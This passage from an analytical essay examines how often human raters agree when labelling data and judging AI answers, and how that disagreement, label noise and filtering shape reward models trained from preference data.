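In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu is harsher, concluding that after 40 years and $200 million there is no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. That verdict is fair to Lenat's original aim but less fair to Cyc's ideas, because Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in it, such as ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives.

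### What the successful work had in common

GO succeeded even though its curators often recorded different terms, so high agreement can't explain its success. Three projects are too few to isolate the causes, but some of the differences between them probably matter.

GO covers only a few aspects of proteins, while BFO and Cyc were meant to cover everything. The uses of Cyc that Lenat and Marcus describe in most detail were narrow, such as tracing a mutation's effects, and for each one the staff could add the facts and shortcuts it needed.

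Experiments can also settle some disputes between curators about proteins. If two curators disagree about whether a protein helps cells stick together, a laboratory can test it, but no experiment would show whether clubbing is one process or many. Even so, annotations of physical things don't always match. The anatomy curators were describing bones and glands, and they matched exactly only 26% of the time, while all eight BFO experts agreed that "tourist" is a role, even though a role is not a physical object.

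The most important difference is probably that near misses do much less damage in GO than in BFO. BFO's categories exclude one another, and its main division is between things that persist, such as sites, and things that happen, such as processes. If one ontology classifies flood plains as sites and another classifies them as spatiotemporal intervals, which BFO counts among the things that happen, combining the two produces a contradiction. Stevens and colleagues warn that such errors can make large parts of an ontology unusable.

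An ontology also needs people to keep correcting it. GO curators ask the editors for a change when a term is missing or in the wrong place, and the editors suggest replacements for terms they withdraw. The anatomy project led to 131 new terms in public ontologies. The terms its curators had added also brought the computer program's annotations an average of 26% closer to the reference standard across four measures.

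But long maintenance is not enough, since Cyc's staff worked on it for four decades. They tried larger teams and found that total output usually fell, partly because the work became less coherent. GO takes corrections from curators at many organisations who use its terms every day, while Cyc was a closed commercial system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc being closed and commercial may be why few researchers outside the company took up its approach.

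## How far people agree when they judge AI answers

Clinical coders and gene curators work from written definitions, but the first companies to train chatbots on human feedback gave their raters much less guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as having largely let its raters "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That same year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its raters. Because the two figures measure agreement between different groups, they don't show which company's raters were more consistent.

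Buyl and colleagues also looked for labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data that are hard to justify. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots. On some pairs, at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other. Raters chose the answer that no principle favoured on 28.9% of these pairs. This figure is not an error rate, because Anthropic had not given the raters these principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. But it is high for pairs that one would expect to be fairly easy.

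### Agreement rates in 2025 and 2026

Professionals who take their time don't agree much more often than the InstructGPT raters did. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had people from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by human professionals in their own occupation. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The raters agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random would score 50% if they never chose ties, and 56% if they chose them a third of the time.

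The professionals considered 89% of the tasks well specified, so unclear instructions probably weren't the main reason for the disagreement. Raters often considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the raters are just as careful.

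Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, deliberately made the comparisons hard by discarding AI-written research reports with obvious faults and keeping the two best on each question. At least three people, all with a master's degree or higher, then chose the better of the two. These judges were unanimous on 57.8% of the 5,651 pairs.

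Three smaller experiments show how much agreement depends on the question. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they compared research ideas and could call a tie. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of AI outputs. Their protocol set out four aspects to compare, and they chose among four labels, including two kinds of tie.

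| What people compared | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues | 71%, with half credit for ties | – |
| Research reports, Lv and colleagues | 71% | 0.43 |
| Persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 0.12 |
| Research ideas, *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 44% | – |
| AI outputs under a set protocol, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 78% (calculated) | 0.71 |

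Two people choosing at random among three options would agree only a third of the time, so the 44% for research ideas is closer to the other figures than it looks. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 58%, which includes that rate, so these raters may have done no better than chance. People using the set protocol agreed most, although they had the most labels to choose from. This shows that people can apply such a protocol consistently, but not that following it identifies the better answer.

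AI judges agree with each other much more than people do. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 82% of the comparisons of research ideas. They may judge better than people, or they may only share habits because they were trained on similar text. The AI judge of persuasive arguments matched the majority of raters 72% of the time, while two raters matched each other 56% of the time. That comparison favors the AI, because a majority vote evens out individual raters' mistakes and is easier to match than a single rater.

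A high agreement rate can also mean very little. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts who checked an AI program's annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. The experts marked nearly every annotation "correct", so they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

### What filtering does to the figures

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports the highest published agreement, a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each comparison. They used a six-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels, so a −3 against a 3 lowers it far more than a −1 against a 1.

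The researchers calculated this kappa after removing much of the disagreement. For each comparison, they kept only the three labels closest to one another, and they dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest labels would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the researchers would drop the comparison.

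In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of filter to an earlier dataset. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the filter, and 0.878 once they had also excluded comparisons whose average label was close to zero.

A filter like this produces a high kappa almost regardless of how people label. If three raters picked one of the six options at random, their labels would fall within two points of each other on about 28% of comparisons, and weighted kappa on those comparisons would be about 0.8. The real filter removed only 10% of the comparisons, so Wang and colleagues' raters were clearly not guessing. But the measure of their agreement is 0.489, because 0.878 covers only the comparisons kept for training. The newer dataset's kappa before filtering is probably well below 0.89 too.

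Checking labels can also raise agreement without discarding the hard cases. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers had gone over every annotation at least twice. The rise doesn't show whether the reviewers reduced label noise by catching misreadings or imposed a convention by moving scores towards their own idea of a 3 or a 4.

Rating conventions seem to differ between the companies that supply raters. In the *HelpSteer3* data, raters from one company mostly said one answer was clearly better, while raters from another, who handled languages other than English, tended to choose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier.

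### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the disagreements that such filters remove. They used two datasets that keep each rater's labels: MultiPref, with four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters clearly preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These percentages leave out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

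The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
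| Style: length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | A technical or a plain account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | Whether to discuss physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
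| Refusal: ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both answers refuse | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Error in an answer | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, not their mistakes. Many disagreements about length and format look like differences in convention, while disagreements about refusals are closer to differences in concept.

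The evidence against rater mistakes as a cause of disagreement is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers found causes by examining the pairs, and almost any two AI answers differ in length, so someone looking for a cause will often find a difference in length. The text doesn't show whether a rater clicked on the wrong answer. The "error" row counts pairs in which an AI answer contained a mistake, so it doesn't measure label noise either. A rater may have missed the mistake through carelessness, lacked the knowledge to spot it, or seen it and thought it unimportant.

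With only 50 pairs per dataset, the 24% for errors could easily be as low as 14% or as high as 37%. The three researchers also disagreed about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into those in the data, the task and the annotator, and separately distinguishes systematic from random variation. A preference for short answers is systematic if an annotator applies it every time. But the ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days often changed their answers, so at least some apparent preferences don't last.

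### HealthBench: 60,896 judgments by physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions, uses written criteria instead of asking which answer is better. A physician reads a conversation and an AI answer, then decides whether the answer meets one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

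The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is higher than the rates for GDPval or the research reports. But they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians would often both say yes by chance. Agreement expected by chance is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, so kappa is about (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.36. This estimate treats every case as having two physicians, which is true of 94% of them. After correcting for chance, the physicians agreed slightly less than the people who compared research reports.

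Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the yes-or-no labels among three sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician: some say yes more often than others | 2.4% |
| The criterion: some are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

They interpret the 81.8% as noise, either because physicians judge particular cases differently or because the same physician might judge differently on another day. That figure is too high for noise alone, because their model has a term for the physician and a term for the criterion but none for the case. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the difference between their labels goes into "everything else" even when all the physicians agree on both labels.

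By a rough calculation, about 60 points of the 81.8% in "everything else" are real disagreement. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. That is about 62% of the model's total variance of 0.18. Physicians' general leniency explains 2.4 points of that, which leaves about 60. The other 22 points come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on, so more than a quarter of what looks like noise is information about which answers were better.

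The physicians disagreed most when a question left something out. An earlier panel of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Physicians who don't know whether a treatment works can still agree that an answer should include this uncertainty. But if a user asks about a drug dose without giving the patient's age, one physician may want the AI to ask for it and another may want it to give the usual adult dose with a warning.

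This result fits the explanation that some disagreement comes from missing information, but the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared different conversations, which may have differed in other ways. A better test would be to add the missing details to the same conversations and ask physicians to judge them again.

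### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis or ADHD, and had four AI models answer each one. After a 90-minute practice session with the scoring guide, three psychiatrists each independently scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

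The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09, for how well an answer stated the AI's limits, to 0.30, for active listening. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The average was also 0.60 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

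In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities, and Expert B said there is no objective test for a good response. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could drive them away. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI usually can't know.

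The experts disagreed most clearly about how answers should acknowledge the AI's limits. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A had scored 4.

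On this quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. Alpha can be negative because one rater is stricter than another, even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If one person gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had said any answer was better than another. Much of the disagreement between A and C is a difference in strictness like this. It matters less for preference labels, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same answer from a pair.

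Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would have helped, because the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. But for the AI's limits, the scoring guide could have stated whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. A and C would then probably have given similar scores, even if they still disagreed on the principle.

Some of the evidence for coherent outlooks is also doubtful. Jafari and colleagues take Expert C's scores of 4.7 to 4.8 for potential harm to mean that C saw more danger in the answers, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every quality. If that applied to harm, C considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may partly have been finding reasons for scores they had already given.

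### Judging facts, features and business ideas

Physicians agree much more when they judge whether an answer is factually correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark AI answers to 200 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards for a German medical exam. Any two physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. Unlike the psychiatrists, they had no practice session and no discussion.

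The physicians had the correct answer in front of them, so they needed much less medical knowledge. They could also abstain, and Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the calculation. In the full set of 3,800 questions, the typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Agreement would probably have been lower if everyone had been required to decide.

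The same ten physicians agreed poorly on whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of 0.21, compared with 0.60 for correctness. The people and questions were the same, so the difference must come from what they had to judge. Most disputes about correctness can be settled by checking a reference answer, but the flashcard has no equivalent for difficulty.

Kraus and Kroll arrange labelling tasks on a scale that fits these results. The scale runs from things anyone can observe, such as how many times a name appears in a document, through patterns that guidelines can define but that still have borderline cases, to judgments that depend on a person's background and beliefs. Marking an answer against a reference is near the observable end, and deciding how an AI should talk to a suicidal person is near the personal end.

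The subject of mental health alone does not explain the psychiatrists' low agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated narrower features of AI answers to people seeking emotional support. Kappa was 0.80 for how far an answer soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for reframing runs from 0.39 to 0.85. Even so, people seem to agree more easily on what an answer does than on whether it should do it.

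If raters follow different standards, one remedy is to ask them to write the standards down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps a model predict an expert's scores. Nine people who worked in language technology or the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert, using a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. They then repeated this with the expert's stated criteria added.

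The criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. They made no difference for one expert and helped slightly for another. Adding the experts' reasoning about sample proposals didn't help much either.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. That is plausible, but a small model may also have been unable to use the criteria. Even without the criteria, the model predicted the exact score only 20% to 39% of the time, and the editing technique was designed for correcting facts. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may not describe how they scored them.

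When experts scored some proposals again after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many proposals this involved, and 37.5% could be as few as three scores out of eight.

### Why the individual rater seems to matter in one study and not the other

In HealthBench, differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in labels, while in the psychiatry study individual outlooks seem to explain much of the disagreement. These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the 2.4% measures only differences in how lenient each physician is on average.

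Suppose two physicians judge 100 answers, of which 50 send the user to a doctor and 50 give direct advice. One physician accepts only the referrals and the other accepts only the direct advice, so they are equally lenient but disagree about every answer. In Borgohain and Mariathas's model, none of this disagreement would be attributed to the physicians, and all of it would fall under "everything else". HealthBench's physicians could therefore have outlooks as different as the psychiatrists' without raising the 2.4%.

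The number of raters matters too. One unusually strict person among 186 hardly affects the total. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the psychiatry study, by contrast, Expert C provided a third of all the scores. Jafari and colleagues had also chosen the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and approaches, which made disagreement more likely.

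Finally, a rater's general strictness has less room to affect a yes-or-no criterion than a five-point scale. Two psychiatrists can disagree about what deserves a 4 for stating the AI's limits. They would disagree much less about whether the AI states in its answer that it is an AI.

Overall agreement was low in both studies. HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 is partly due to differences between criteria, because some are met far more often than others. Within a single criterion, the rough division of the variance above gives agreement of about 22 / (22 + 62) = 0.26. Kappa and the intraclass correlation are nearly equal for yes-or-no labels, so this figure can be compared with the psychiatrists' range of 0.09 to 0.30, and it is close to the top of that range.

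Neither study had anyone judge the same answer twice, so some apparent differences in outlook may reflect individual judgments that would change on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

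## What rater disagreement does to a reward model

A reward model gives each answer one score, however much the raters disagreed about it. The invented datasets A, B and C make the effect of this easy to calculate. In A, raters make random slips on every pair. In B, they choose at random on 54% of pairs. In C, two equal camps of raters hold opposite views on 54% of pairs.

### Coin tosses and firm opinions give the same scores

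In dataset A, about 84% of the labels on each pair favour the better answer. The Bradley–Terry gap that fits this split is ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.65 points. In B and C, the labels on 54% of the pairs split evenly, so the fitted gap for those pairs is zero. On the other 46%, the raters are unanimous, so a larger gap always lowers the loss a little. The gap would keep growing unless developers stopped the training or penalised large scores.

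| Dataset | Fitted gap | Best possible accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 1.65 on every pair | 84% |
| B | Zero on 54% of pairs, very large on the rest | 73% |
| C | Zero on 54% of pairs, very large on the rest | 73% |

A reward model for B or C can correctly predict at most 73% of the labels, which is all of those on the unanimous pairs and half of the rest. No amount of training would raise that figure, though a developer who saw it might order more.

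A gap of zero means the language model may as well give either answer. That is right for B, where the raters have no real preference. In C, every rater has a firm preference, and either answer will disappoint half of them. If the developer discards the raters' identities, the labels in B and C look the same, and no training method can tell the two cases apart.

Real camps are rarely equal. If 60% of the raters in C liked thorough answers and 40% liked short ones, the gap on the disputed pairs would be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points in favour of the thorough answer. The next stage of training magnifies this small gap. Developers usually train the language model to get a high score, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If that training works perfectly, the odds between two answers are multiplied by *e* raised to the gap divided by the weight of the penalty. With a weight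 of 0.1, that factor is about 57. A model that originally gave both answers equally often would now give the thorough one 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters prefer the short one.

Binary labels also don't record how strongly each side prefers its answer. The gap would still be 0.405 if the majority barely noticed the difference and the minority found long answers unusable.

### Random slips shrink gaps but keep the order

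Suppose careful raters would prefer answer X with probability *p*, and slips then reverse each label with probability *e*, the flip rate. The share of labels that favour X becomes

e + (1 − 2e)p

If the flip rate is below one half, this share is above 50% exactly when *p* is. Slips therefore narrow the gap between the two scores without changing which answer scores higher. With a flip rate of 20%, a true gap of 3 points shrinks to about 1.2, and a gap of 1 point to about 0.6.

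Slips increase the number of labels a developer needs. If they flip 20% of labels, the split in raters' preferences is only 60% as far from even as it would otherwise be. For close pairs, detecting that smaller difference equally reliably takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). At a flip rate of 40%, it takes 25 times as many.

Most datasets have only a few labels per pair, so accidental errors have to cancel out across similar pairs. A large network can also memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected training loss is a weighted sum of the loss on correct labels and the loss on wrong ones. Training that reduces the total too far will start to fit the wrong labels.

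Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that clear preferences make learning more efficient. They derive an upper limit on the true reward lost by always choosing the answer with the highest learned score. With no assumption about how clear the preferences are, this limit is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. If the best answer almost always wins by a clear margin, the limit is close to proportional to the squared error. Cutting the squared error to a thousandth would then cut the limit to about a thousandth, instead of a tenth.

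The proof assumes that everyone shares one true reward function. Under that assumption, two answers that split the camps in C evenly are equally good, so choosing either one loses no reward.

Errors that raters share do not cancel out. If a confident but wrong claim about a drug convinces 70% of raters, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher, and adding a thousand raters from the same pool will only make the 70% estimate more precise. The model may also learn to reward a confident tone on other subjects.

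### Experiments that add noise

In an early experiment, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added noise to preference labels for summaries and dialogue (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*). Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points.

Label noise affected reward models less in a newer experiment. For *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The labels run from −3 to 3, so a random replacement reverses the preference three times in seven. The table gives the share of reversed labels and the model's accuracy on two tests of whether it scores the better answer higher.

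| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (calculated) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Reversing about a fifth of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.6 points on one test and 2.5 on the other. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, from 89.7% to 87.8% when half the labels were random. On difficult chat questions, it fell from 72.8% to 63.6%.

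Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels by one level, for example from "better" to "slightly better". Even when they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. They call this noise "systematic", but each label moved up or down at random, and a one-level shift can't reverse a preference. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a consistent habit among raters, such as always favouring the longer answer, would affect a reward model. Accuracy in these runs ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend, so differences of three or four points between single runs may be due to chance.

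Pan and colleagues reversed labels on individual answers instead of pairs, then measured how much of the variation in clean test labels the reward model's scores explained. With their own noise-resistant method, raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% lowered this share from 37.6% to 30.8% on HelpSteer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it fell only from 79.1% to 77.2%. The harm done by a given flip rate can evidently vary with how easy the judgments are to learn.

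### Correcting the labels on medical calculations

Real errors often have a pattern, unlike artificial noise, which is usually random. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) studied real errors in MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with questions such as "What is the patient's Glasgow Coma Score?" The original answers came from software rather than raters. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note, and scripts did the arithmetic. One script counted a value twice, which would produce the same kind of error in note after note.

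The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, work out each answer five times using web search and a code interpreter. They kept a new label if at least four attempts agreed. About 32% of the original test labels differed from the new ones, including 7% for which the new label was "cannot be computed".

Ye and colleagues then trained the same language model, Qwen3-8B, twice on the same 4,593 problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the original labels and the other rewarded answers that matched the new ones, with no reward model in either run. Test accuracy was 62.6% with the original labels and 71.4% with the new ones, a gain they report as 8.7 points. The new labels also did better under all nine combinations of training settings they tried.

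The researchers scored both runs against the new labels, which favours the model trained on them. Doctors who worked out 50 answers without seeing either label matched the new label 37 times and the original 10 times. That supports the corrections, although the researchers had picked these cases from the largest disagreements.

Some of the 8.7-point gain may come from learning to say that a score could not be computed, rather than from better calculation. This was the right answer to 7.4% of the test questions, but a model trained on the original labels was never rewarded for giving it. In the extreme case, that difference alone would explain most of the gain.

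Other differences between the labels were matters of convention. To compare methadone with morphine, older US guidance multiplied doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A daily methadone dose of 70 mg therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the older guidance or 329 mg under the current guidance, and the question didn't specify which to use. Many notes also covered several visits, with no indication of which one to score. A model trained on one set of choices will do better on a test that uses the same choices.

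Disputed labels could do more harm in preference data than in calculations, where the loss was 8.7 points with 32% of labels in dispute. A reversed preference label always rewards the worse answer. But if the label for a calculation is a strange number, the model will probably never produce it, so no answer earns the reward and the model learns little from the question.

### Estimating the noise in public datasets

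Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source program that searches for label errors, to estimate the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier trained on other items to predict each item's label. For each label, it averages the classifier's confidence in that label across the items that carry it. It flags an item when the classifier's confidence in a different label exceeds that label's average. The method assumes that a label is probably wrong if it differs from the labels of similar items.

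A minority opinion can contradict a classifier's prediction just as a mistake does. Suppose every pair consists of a thorough answer and a short one, in random order, and 70% of raters always prefer the thorough one while the rest always prefer the short one. A good classifier will give the thorough answer a 70% chance of being chosen. Its average confidence in the label the rater chose is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Each minority label contradicts a 70% prediction, which is above 58%, so Cleanlab's basic rule flags them all. It therefore estimates that 30% of the labels are wrong, although no rater made a mistake.

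The estimate also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. If 46% of the pairs were unanimous, the average confidence would rise to 77%. The 70% predictions would then fall below that average, so the program would flag none of the minority's labels.

The high figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, probably has a simpler cause too. Its training set has 160,800 pairs, and Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice that, so they seem to have treated each answer as a separate item labeled "chosen" or "rejected". But a mediocre answer is "chosen" when paired with a worse one and "rejected" when paired with a better one, so a classifier that sees one answer at a time will often contradict a label that was right for the pair. In HelpSteer, raters scored each answer on its own, so its 3.6% does not measure the same thing as the 39% for HH-RLHF.

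Anthropic's agreement figure also suggests that an error rate of 39% is too high. If raters were wrong 39% of the time, they would agree on 61% of pairs with researchers who never made a mistake. Anthropic reported about 63% agreement, and its researchers presumably made some mistakes.

A low estimate doesn't prove that raters agreed, either. In HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465 before reviewers went over the scores.

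### Filtering and relabelling

The simplest response to noisy labels is to remove the suspicious ones. Pan and colleagues built a training method that matches labelled answers with the model's predictions. It penalises a match if the texts differ or the label contradicts the prediction, and leaves the most heavily penalised part of the data unmatched. With 20% of the labels reversed, the model's scores explained 30.8% of the variation on HelpSteer, compared with 8.7% under ordinary training.

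The benefit was smaller when the reward models were used to train a language model. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% with the ordinary reward model to 74.5% with the filtered one.

Filtering removes unusual labels on the assumption that they are wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the errors follow a pattern that looks like a genuine preference. They also use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how much data to leave out. On HH-RLHF, that would mean leaving out 39% of the labels, many of which may be correct or come from a minority with different tastes.

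In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered preference data on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs and had people check a small part. Language models and reward models, guided by those human judgments, checked the rest. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, but adding checked pairs did.

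Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels that had failed the checks, instead of discarding those pairs. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. Reversing random labels would not have helped, so many of these labels were probably wrong, at least by the standards of the tests. But the researchers used the human-labelled pairs in the first, much smaller stage of the project, so most of the reversed labels came from software. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how often people make mistakes.

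### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer can also keep every label and change the loss. In the simplest version, the model calculates the Bradley–Terry probability *p* that a rater prefers one answer, then converts it to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, the expected share of labels favoring that answer if a fraction *e* of labels are flipped at random. The loss compares this adjusted probability with the label, which reduces the influence of a single contradictory label on the scores. For example, if the flip rate is 16% and the model scores one answer three points higher than the other, the loss for a label favoring the lower-scored answer is 1.65 instead of 3.05.

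In Pan and colleagues' tests with 20% flips, a correction of this kind raised the explained variation from 8.7% to 11.6% on HelpSteer and from 64.2% to 66.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF. More elaborate corrections, which estimate how the noise varies between items, reached 22.2% and 73.8%.

The correction works if the disagreement comes from random flips. On dataset A, it would recover the fact that one answer in each pair is better. If raters instead fall into unequal camps, it increases the majority's advantage. For example, if 70% of raters prefer thorough answers, the gap without the correction is 0.85 points. Correcting for 16% flips treats some of the minority's labels as slips and raises the gap to about 1.35. If the minority were 16%, the correction would treat all of its labels as slips.

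### Ordinal and distributional rewards

A reward model can also learn from how strongly raters prefer an answer, instead of a binary label. Afsharrad and colleagues divide the possible gaps between two answers' scores into bands with learned thresholds. Suppose the band for "about the same" runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If answer X scores one point higher than answer Y, the model predicts that a rater will prefer X with 62% probability, call it a tie with 20% and prefer Y with 18%. Further thresholds separate "slightly better" from "better".

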